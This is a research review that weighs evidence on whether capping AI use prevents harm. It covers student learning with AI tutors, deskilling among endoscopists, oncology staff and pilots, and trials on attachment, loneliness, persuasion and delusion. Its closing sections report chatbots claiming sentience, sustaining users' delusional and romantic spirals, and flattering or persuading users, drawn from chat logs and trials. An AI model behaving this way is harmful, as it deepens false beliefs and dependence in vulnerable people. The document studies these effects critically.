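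The points penalty worked more like a usage cap, in that it reduced how often people used the assistant but evidently didn't improve how they used it. It cut the odds that people would consult the assistant at all on a given problem by about 60 percent, but test scores did not improve. When people who had only the penalty did use the assistant, they asked for the full answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people who had only the feedback.

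This doesn't completely separate the effect of how people used the assistant from the effect of how much they used it. Maier and colleagues treated frequency of use only as an exploratory question. The feedback group also seems to have used the assistant somewhat less, and reminders to check one's own understanding might improve scores without changing how anyone uses AI. Still, if the number of uses mattered most, the penalty should have helped.

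Access to the assistant did no clear harm in this experiment. The group with AI alone scored 3 points lower than the group without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the margin of error doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Liu's second experiment. Maier and colleagues suspect that requiring people to ask explicitly for an answer helped. Fewer than 40 percent of the group with AI alone ever did so, whereas 61 percent of Liu's AI users said they mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues had also told people about the unaided test in advance, which gave them a reason to practise.

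### What a message cap would count

If asking for answers causes most of the harm, a cap on messages is poorly targeted. Suppose two students each get 20 messages a day. One types "answer?" for each problem and can get through 20 problems without solving any himself. The other asks for a hint, tries a step and has the assistant check it, so she might use five messages per problem and reach the limit after four problems. The cap limits the second student more, although she is the one learning, and gives her a reason to ask for answers instead.

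Capping the share of problems done with AI avoids this, because both students have to do the remaining problems alone. Charging for each piece of the solution, as in Wu's experiment, should also avoid it, since a full answer costs more than a hint. But the penalty in Maier's experiment followed the same principle and had no clear benefit, perhaps because the points were worth nothing.

A cap could still change how people use AI. A student with three requests left may make a serious attempt at a problem before using one. People in Wu's experiment solved problems faster after expensive help, which fits that explanation. To test it, researchers would have to assign people different limits and measure how long they work before asking for help.

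### One dose, tested at once

In separate studies, Liu, Wu, Maier and their colleagues gave each person one short period of AI use, then looked for a loss within minutes, in the same session. This gives only one point on a dose-response curve, which isn't enough to show how any loss changes with more exposure.

If people in Liu's second fractions experiment kept losing 6 points for every 11 problems they did with AI, they would be unable to solve any fractions after about 140 problems, so the loss can't keep growing at that rate. The experiment can't show when the loss would level off or fade. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects build up or weaken with daily use, or whether they last even a few hours.

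Some studies are longer. The sessions in Bastani's experiment covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum in three school grades, and Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect of AI did not differ significantly between shorter and longer interventions. This is weak evidence that harms do not build up, because studies of different lengths also differ in their students, tools and tests.

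Judging usage caps requires knowing how well people recover their skills once they use AI less, and this has not been measured. A student who has practised fractions too little can presumably catch up by practising, about as quickly as anyone else learns them, but it is unclear whether a doctor would regain an old skill as easily.

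## Field studies of professionals who work with AI

Most of the experiments on learning lasted less than an hour and tested people who were still acquiring a skill. Field studies follow professionals who mastered a skill before AI arrived and then worked with it for months. These studies are much closer to the situation of the radiologist in the opening example, but they are less controlled because patients and workloads also change during those months.

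### Colonoscopy at four Polish centres

Much of the debate about deskilling concerns one study of colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

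Four Polish centres began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, in which the software was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

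Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before AI software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) when they worked without it afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

In the second period, the endoscopists also did 734 examinations with AI, about 39 each. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, so that doctors could get used to it. Counting all of those as assisted would bring the average to about 60. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, a small amount of AI use was enough to cause it.

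The Polish researchers suspect that doctors come to rely on the software and are then less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths for them, which is consistent with this explanation. But that experiment measured what doctors do while the AI is on, and the Polish study has no data on where doctors looked once it was off.

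### Other explanations for the fall

No group of endoscopists went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomised all of the later patients.

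The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the higher share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30 percent lower in the second period, and 31 percent lower after adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms. But the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients.

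Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, although the extra examinations partly replaced screening, so their total workload may not have grown much. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends looking while pulling the camera out. Those data would help to show whether the doctors hurried, and Zhou thinks withdrawal time could have had a significant effect on detection.

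The AI-assisted examinations don't show whether the endoscopists lost skill. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Chance could explain the difference, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for only part of the skill it had eroded. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In a randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so if even a doctor with undiminished skill would have found adenomas in only 21 percent of these patients unaided, AI would have raised the figure to about 25 percent.

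The fall also varied greatly between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two centres with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, even without AI. Excluding Centre 3, the overall fall shrinks to about 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. The same pattern appears when the endoscopists are grouped by sex. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent.

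Other measures did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, and eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. These lesions are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline. But if the endoscopists did lose skill, they may mostly have become worse at noticing small growths, which matter less to patients.

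Budzyń and colleagues chose a period of three months on each side because very experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time for other reasons. But with such a short period, nobody can tell from their data whether the loss kept growing, levelled off or disappeared by the summer.

### Does working without AI half the time protect a skill?

The Polish trial happened to impose something like a cap on the share of work done with AI. The software was on for 53 percent of the examinations in the second period, and the doctors couldn't choose to use it more because it switched on and off automatically by date.

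If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, then doing almost half of their work without AI did not fully protect these doctors. That would be evidence against the view that a lenient cap preserves skill completely. It would also fit Frigerio and colleagues' model, which predicts a partial loss under partial use.

However, the study can't show whether the cap helped, because it had no comparison group of doctors who used AI for every examination. Such doctors might have lost 12 points instead of 6, or might also have lost 6. The result doesn't show that a stricter cap would fail too, because no centre used AI for only a tenth of its patients.

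The doctors were also tested on days without AI while they still had it on other days. Someone who expects the software back tomorrow may pay less attention today, without having lost any ability. A cap on the share of tasks done with AI would keep doctors in this situation, so the lapse would matter to patients whatever its cause. But if inattention is the cause, more unassisted practice might not fix it, while removing the software entirely might.

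### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of 5,013 examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

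| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists' performance barely changed, although they had each done about 180 AI-assisted examinations, at least three times as many as the Polish doctors did in the period studied. If exposure alone determined the decline, the Norwegians' performance should have fallen more.

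The two results conflict less than they seem to. After AI was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower than at the start, with an interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The lower end corresponds to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and much of what AI adds in colonoscopy is detecting tiny adenomas. A decline only in spotting those would have shown up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one.

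In the experienced group, the examinations after AI was removed took place an average of four months after the assisted ones. Normal results from the later months would have made any loss that lasted only a few weeks look smaller.

The less experienced group found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but after adjustment for differences in patients there was essentially no change. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, and conclude that there was neither upskilling nor deskilling. But these doctors were early in their careers, and the average examination in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first, so they might have been expected to improve anyway. Without a group that trained with no AI, the study can't rule out that the software slowed their learning, a shortfall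 that would count under Wang and Baiocchi's definition. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and has a similar limit. AI helped trainees find more adenomas while it was on, but the review lists their unaided performance after training with it as the priority question for future research.

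A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues lasted much longer. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors there also usually worked with AI only part of the time. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of 25 percent or more kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. This is the opposite of the Polish pattern, in which detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been high.

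Detection rates may not capture everything that matters. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than those using it, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths. However, the study matched patients but didn't randomise them, and invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker. If the letter is right, the harm comes from using AI during the examination itself, so a cap would reduce it in direct proportion to the cut in use, as with any per-event harm.

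### A year with AI in radiation oncology

Hospitals already collect detection rates, but in many jobs nobody measures unaided skill, so researchers have to ask the workers. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year at a North American hospital system with five sites, which had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who work out the dose each part of the body receives) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people think aloud while working.

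The system was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. But Ehsan and colleagues noticed that a dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand before choosing one now often stopped at one or two. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

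In an informal test during a workshop, the researchers also asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. The paper doesn't report how long they took, either in the test or before they had AI, and it attributes the accompanying remark about having "unlearned" some techniques to a physicist. With about two participants, no earlier measurement and no comparison group, the test is closer to an anecdote than to an estimate of lost skill.

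The observations are more useful for describing how a loss of skill might begin. The dosimetrist got practice from drafting alternatives by hand, and she gave up much of it without anyone deciding that she should. This could happen without any change in her caseload, so a count of assisted plans would not have shown it. People also relied on the AI to different degrees. Some veterans ignored its plan when a patient's anatomy was unusual, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases.

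A few people limited their own use. One made at least one plan a week without the system. One team bet a coffee on who could best predict the system's output before running it, which required everyone to think through the case first but left the number of assisted plans unchanged. Nobody tested whether either habit preserved skill.

### Confidence in one's own ability

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 percent to 96 percent, while the share who felt able to solve difficult problems by themselves fell from 90.0 percent to 72.7 percent.

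These percentages come from very few people. Two of 20 respondents lacked confidence in the first survey, compared with six of 22 in the third, a difference that chance could easily produce. The respondents also changed between surveys, with 21 in the first, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Students made up 43 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the third.

Even a reliable fall in confidence would not show that skill had fallen. Each survey included the same four mathematics problems, and overall accuracy was 75.0, 76.1 and 72.3 percent. Accuracy barely changed, but people could use ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure unaided ability either. In the last survey, 94 percent of those who rated their solution to the hardest problem thought it was correct, but fewer than half of the submitted answers were. (One table in the paper puts the correct share at 48 percent and another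 at 13 percent.) People this overconfident might lose confidence because they have learned something about their limits.

The oncology staff's reports have the same weakness. A dosimetrist who says she has become slower may be right, or she may be comparing her manual speed with the AI's. Self-reports can also miss a real loss, as with the students in Bastani's study, who didn't notice that they had learned less.

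### What happened to pilots' skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators with the automation switched off. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

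Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This fits the idea that engagement matters as well as hours of use, but pilots who are less attentive in general would show the same pattern. The study also had no data on how the same pilots performed before they flew automated aircraft, so it is better evidence of which skills were weak than of which had declined.

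In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared different pilots at one point in time, but it is some of the better evidence that professionals' skill depends on how much unassisted practice they still get.

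In colonoscopy, the equivalent of hand-flying is steering the camera, which doctors still do themselves. The AI takes over spotting growths, which is closer to noticing a failed instrument. A hospital that tested only its doctors' steering would probably find no problem, even if they had become worse at spotting growths.

### The amount of use and the return of skill

None of these field studies establishes how the size of a skill loss depends on the amount of AI use, and none shows a lost skill returning after use stops. The Norwegian study could have shown a recovery, but it found no clear loss.

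The study's figures allow a rough comparison by amount of AI use. Three of the six experienced endoscopists did between 213 and 312 assisted examinations, and the other three did 100 to 103. The heavier users found polyps in 30.9 percent of examinations before AI and 28.3 percent after it was removed, while the lighter users' rate rose from 20.4 percent to 24.0 percent. One would expect this pattern if more exposure did more harm, but with so few doctors, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The lighter users also started much lower, so they had more room to improve.

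One Canadian analysis relates performance to the amount of AI use, though over hours instead of months. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of the first three examinations of their day but 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 percent all day, so ordinary tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. The researchers suspected that doctors tire of the repeated alerts.

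That decline is in the doctors' performance with AI, so it doesn't show whether they had lost any skill. If alert fatigue is the cause and a night's rest cures it, a limit of three assisted examinations a day would prevent the decline completely, even if the yearly total stayed the same.

Hospitals could learn more from records they already keep. Plotting each doctor's unaided detection rate against the number of AI-assisted examinations they have done so far would give a first dose-response curve. At hospitals that have withdrawn the software, comparing the first 50 examinations afterward with the next 50 would show whether doctors do worse at first and then recover. Both analyses would need many more than 13 or 19 endoscopists and a group that never had AI.

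## Month-long trials and chat logs on attachment and belief

Studies of attachment and belief have come closer to comparing different amounts of exposure than the field studies of skill have. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured what people wanted and believed after one conversation with a chatbot and after about twenty.

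### One conversation or twenty

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. Kirk and colleagues altered it with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more personal, and it joked, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). They call this strength the dose, but it corresponds to what Šucha calls intensity. Total exposure in Kirk and colleagues' study is the number of conversations.

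In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated government policy. For half of the participants, the model could use summaries of their earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the version, the topic and whether the model had this memory. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation under the same random assignments and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Nearly nine in ten people completed each trial.

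At the end, people rated on 100-point scales whether AI assistants are really conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure or pain. They also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who had talked with a warm version than among those who had talked with a cold one.

| Outcome | After about twenty conversations | A month after one conversation |
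|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is conscious | 4.93 points | 0.88 points (could be chance) |
| Wanting AI companionship | 5.83 points | 1.29 points (could be chance) |

Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness only at the end, so the 4.93-point gap between the two groups could come partly from cold versions making people more sceptical. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. Even so, the result fits the definition of belief drift, because everyone talked with the same underlying model and a friendlier manner is hardly evidence that AI systems in general have feelings.

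An effect that appears after twenty conversations but not after one looks cumulative, but it could also come from differences between the volunteers, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial. People willing to talk with a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session. Since each trial compared randomly assigned groups, such a difference would explain the pattern only if it made the month-long volunteers react more strongly to a warm chatbot. This is possible if, for example, more of them were looking for company.

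The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem. People in the long trial answered right after their last conversation, while people in the short trial answered about a month after their only one. A single conversation might have shifted their beliefs just as much at first, with most of the shift gone by the time anyone asked. At least three accounts fit the figures for consciousness:

| What each conversation does to the gap | After one month | After two months | A month after one conversation |
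|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.25 points, which never fade | 4.9 | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Adds 0.63 points, which halve every week | 4.9 | 5.2 | Under 0.05 |
| Restores a full gap of 4.9 points, which mostly fades within a month | 4.9 | 4.9 | Small |

A cap that halved the number of conversations would halve the gap at the end of the month in the first two cases. In the first case, people would still reach 4.9 points a month later, so the cap would only delay the shift. In the second, they would never get much beyond half that shift. In the third, the cap would make almost no difference, because one recent conversation is enough. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to question the single-conversation group immediately and the other group again after a month without the chatbot.

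One measure in the study avoids the timing problem. At the end of their last session, participants learned that the chatbot's servers would be shut down, and could either leave or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month of conversations, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Both groups chose right after talking with the chatbot, so fading can't explain the difference. But people may feel more obliged to say goodbye after a month of paid participation, whatever they think of the chatbot. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones.

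### How quickly a change of mind fades

Other researchers have measured how long the effect of one conversation lasts, mostly for political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which British adults talked for about nine minutes on average with a model trying to persuade them. A month after talking with GPT-4o, they still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change.

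*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

These two results don't fit a constant rate of fading. If an effect shrank to 39 percent of its size each month, less than a hundredth of one percent would remain after ten months. The studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that most of a change fades within weeks, while a small part can last much longer. A usage cap might therefore limit the part that fades but only delay the part that lasts.

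Smaller changes can fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with one of two bots. One discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, and the other talked about cats and dogs. The first bot made people feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone a week later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares an AI dialogue with a textbook passage as ways of correcting false beliefs. The dialogue worked better at first, but its advantage had shrunk after two months. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than people who had received neither.

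The main exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). A chatbot that argued about moral questions moved people's judgements more than a neutral chatbot did, and the difference was slightly larger two weeks later. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result only just reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. The study shows little more than that fading isn't guaranteed.

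None of these experiments tested whether a tenth conversation adds as much as the first. Psychologists have tested this for bare statements, which people tend to rate as truer once they have seen them before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising logarithmically, with the largest increase at the second showing and smaller increases after that. On such a curve, cutting 27 showings to 14 leaves about 80 percent of the increase. If a chatbot's claims work the same way, a cap would have to be very strict to make much difference. But a chatbot also gives reasons and answers objections, so its influence may follow a different curve.

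### What kept growing during the month

Kirk and colleagues measured some outcomes every week or after every conversation, so the trial also shows how effects developed over time. One of the largest effects had fully appeared by the first weekly survey, when participants had had at most five conversations. On a scale from tool to friend, people who talked with warm versions of the AI rated it about 14 points closer to friend than people who talked with cold versions did, and this gap didn't change significantly over the rest of the month. As with the flattening curves described earlier, a cap of two or three conversations a week might prevent very little of this effect.

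The topic of conversation had effects that did grow. The table compares people who discussed emotional and personal matters with those who debated policy.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Gap after week 1 | Gap after week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the AI between conversations | 7.2 points | 10.1 points |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal matters with it | 4.2 points | 9.3 points |

If these are harms, a cap is more likely to reduce them. But the gap in reliance grew by less than half after the first week, so most of it had appeared within the first five conversations.

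Kirk and colleagues also asked people each week how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster among people with warm versions. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so they may have been reacting to that rather than to their total exposure.

People also enjoyed the warm versions less as the month went on. In the first conversation, they rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Addiction researchers distinguish liking from wanting, because a person can go on wanting something that gives them less and less pleasure. Among Kirk's participants, 23 percent became sadder at parting while liking the AI less. Talking with a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one extra case of this pattern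 for every 23 people. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11. This classification uses only the direction of each person's trends, so it counts someone whose feelings barely changed the same as someone in real distress.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, apparently because people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from various companies and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of +0.28. A developer could therefore reduce attachment without limiting use by making a typical model cooler. But making an extremely warm model somewhat cooler could increase attachment.

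None of this clearly affected people's wellbeing. After a month, people with warm and cold versions had the same average emotional health, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Their loneliness and social connections were also about the same. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. But they were no worse off than the single-conversation group, and the policy group was slightly better off than that group. Debating policy may have helped people a little, in which case the emotional conversations did no damage. Attachment that leaves people no worse off is a weak reason for a cap, although a month may be too short for any damage to appear.

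### Heavier use and loneliness

A second month-long trial did find that heavier users were worse off. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint MIT and OpenAI project, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

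People used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from about 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people, even after adjustment for their loneliness and social contact at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it compulsively. The link with emotional dependence was the strongest of the four.

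Fang and colleagues did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to a chatbot more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the breakup came later. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

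Including such a group is feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which people talked every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a fourth group had no AI. The researchers concluded that the flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

The two month-long trials also produced different results on personal conversations. In Fang's trial, people assigned to personal topics became less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics, and among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. In Kirk's trial, emotional topics led to more reliance than policy debates. Both findings may be correct because the comparison groups differ, but they give little support for a cap on personal conversations alone.

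Participants in both trials used AI far less than most caps allow. Kirk's participants talked with the chatbot for between 100 and 200 minutes over the whole month, and Fang's average participant for about 150. ChatGPT's Plus plan allows three hours of voice chat a day, which is more than Fang's average participant used in the month. Even Fang's heaviest user stayed far below Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for teenagers. A cap would have to be stricter than about five minutes a day to restrict a typical participant. Existing caps would therefore not have prevented any of the effects in these trials. They might prevent worse effects among people who talk with chatbots for hours a day, but neither trial studied such people.

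Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied heavier users and assigned exposure at random. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some in that group said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

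Two weeks after the block ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. The benefit may outlast the break, or part of it may come from continued lower use, since they also reported using AI less than before. But ChatGPT's records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference in use between the groups. About 30 percent of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey, and everyone knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have influenced their answers.

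The break helped people more the longer they had held a ChatGPT account, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they had been using it. This resembles the tobacco studies, in which years of smoking mattered more than cigarettes per day. If the same is true of loneliness, a daily cap might do little for a long-time user who would benefit from a complete break. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and people reported their own daily use, probably often inaccurately.

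In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start usually still were, and those who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for later engagement, earlier engagement had no clear direct link with wellbeing. If chatbots caused the difference, the harm would seem to depend on current use rather than total use over time, and cutting down would help even after a year of heavy use. But the researchers measured later engagement and later wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not take part in the second survey.

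### False beliefs within one conversation

The most severe cases of belief drift involve delusions, which researchers can't ethically induce in a trial, so they have to study the chat logs of people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 such people, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Some users came to believe they had discovered new physics or awakened a conscious being. One began by writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a character from it, and fell in love with the character. One of the 19 died by suicide.

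Moore and colleagues used another AI model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. About 15 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21 percent of theirs. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

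These logs can't show how the risk of delusion depends on exposure, because Moore and colleagues included only people who reported harm and whose logs contained signs of delusion. Many other people may have exchanged as many messages and come to no harm.

The logs can show how delusional messages follow one another. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to what appear to be nearly all of the same messages. It has the same form as the recovery equation for skill, except that it counts time in turns of conversation. Each delusional message adds to an influence *z*, which then decays by a fixed fraction at every turn. The chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional depends on

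log-odds = baseline + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂

where z₁ comes from the user's earlier delusional messages, z₂ comes from the chatbot's own, and the two β values give the strength of each. A similar equation covers the user's next message. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column of the table gives the average influence over all the conversations, again in log-odds.

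| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half of it is gone | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message very strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but the effect is nearly gone a few turns later. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest effect overall, roughly tripling, on average, the odds that its next message will be delusional. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start delusional exchanges and chatbots keep them going.

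The model also gives an idea of how fast this builds up. If every chatbot message is delusional and the accumulated influence loses about a quarter of its strength each turn, the total levels off at about four times the influence of one message. It gets more than 90 percent of the way there within ten turns, or about 20 messages counting both sides. A session limit of 100 messages would come much too late to prevent this buildup, although it would stop the exchange from continuing.

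Mehta and colleagues found that a model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. That makes mutual reinforcement more plausible but doesn't prove it. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on the same strange theory, their messages will resemble one another regardless of who is influencing whom. The labels describe what a message contains, but a person can write as if a theory were true without believing it. The model's half-lives are also far too short to describe a belief that lasts overnight.

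### Build-up from one conversation to the next

A session limit could interrupt the strongest influence in Mehta's model, the chatbot's effect on itself, because a new conversation removes most of the chatbot's context. But the user still remembers the earlier conversation and can bring the delusion back with one message.

Some of Moore's participants deliberately tried to do this. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way. Another invented a ritual greeting to check that the same being was still there. For users like these, a session limit could strengthen the delusion, since several already feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot.

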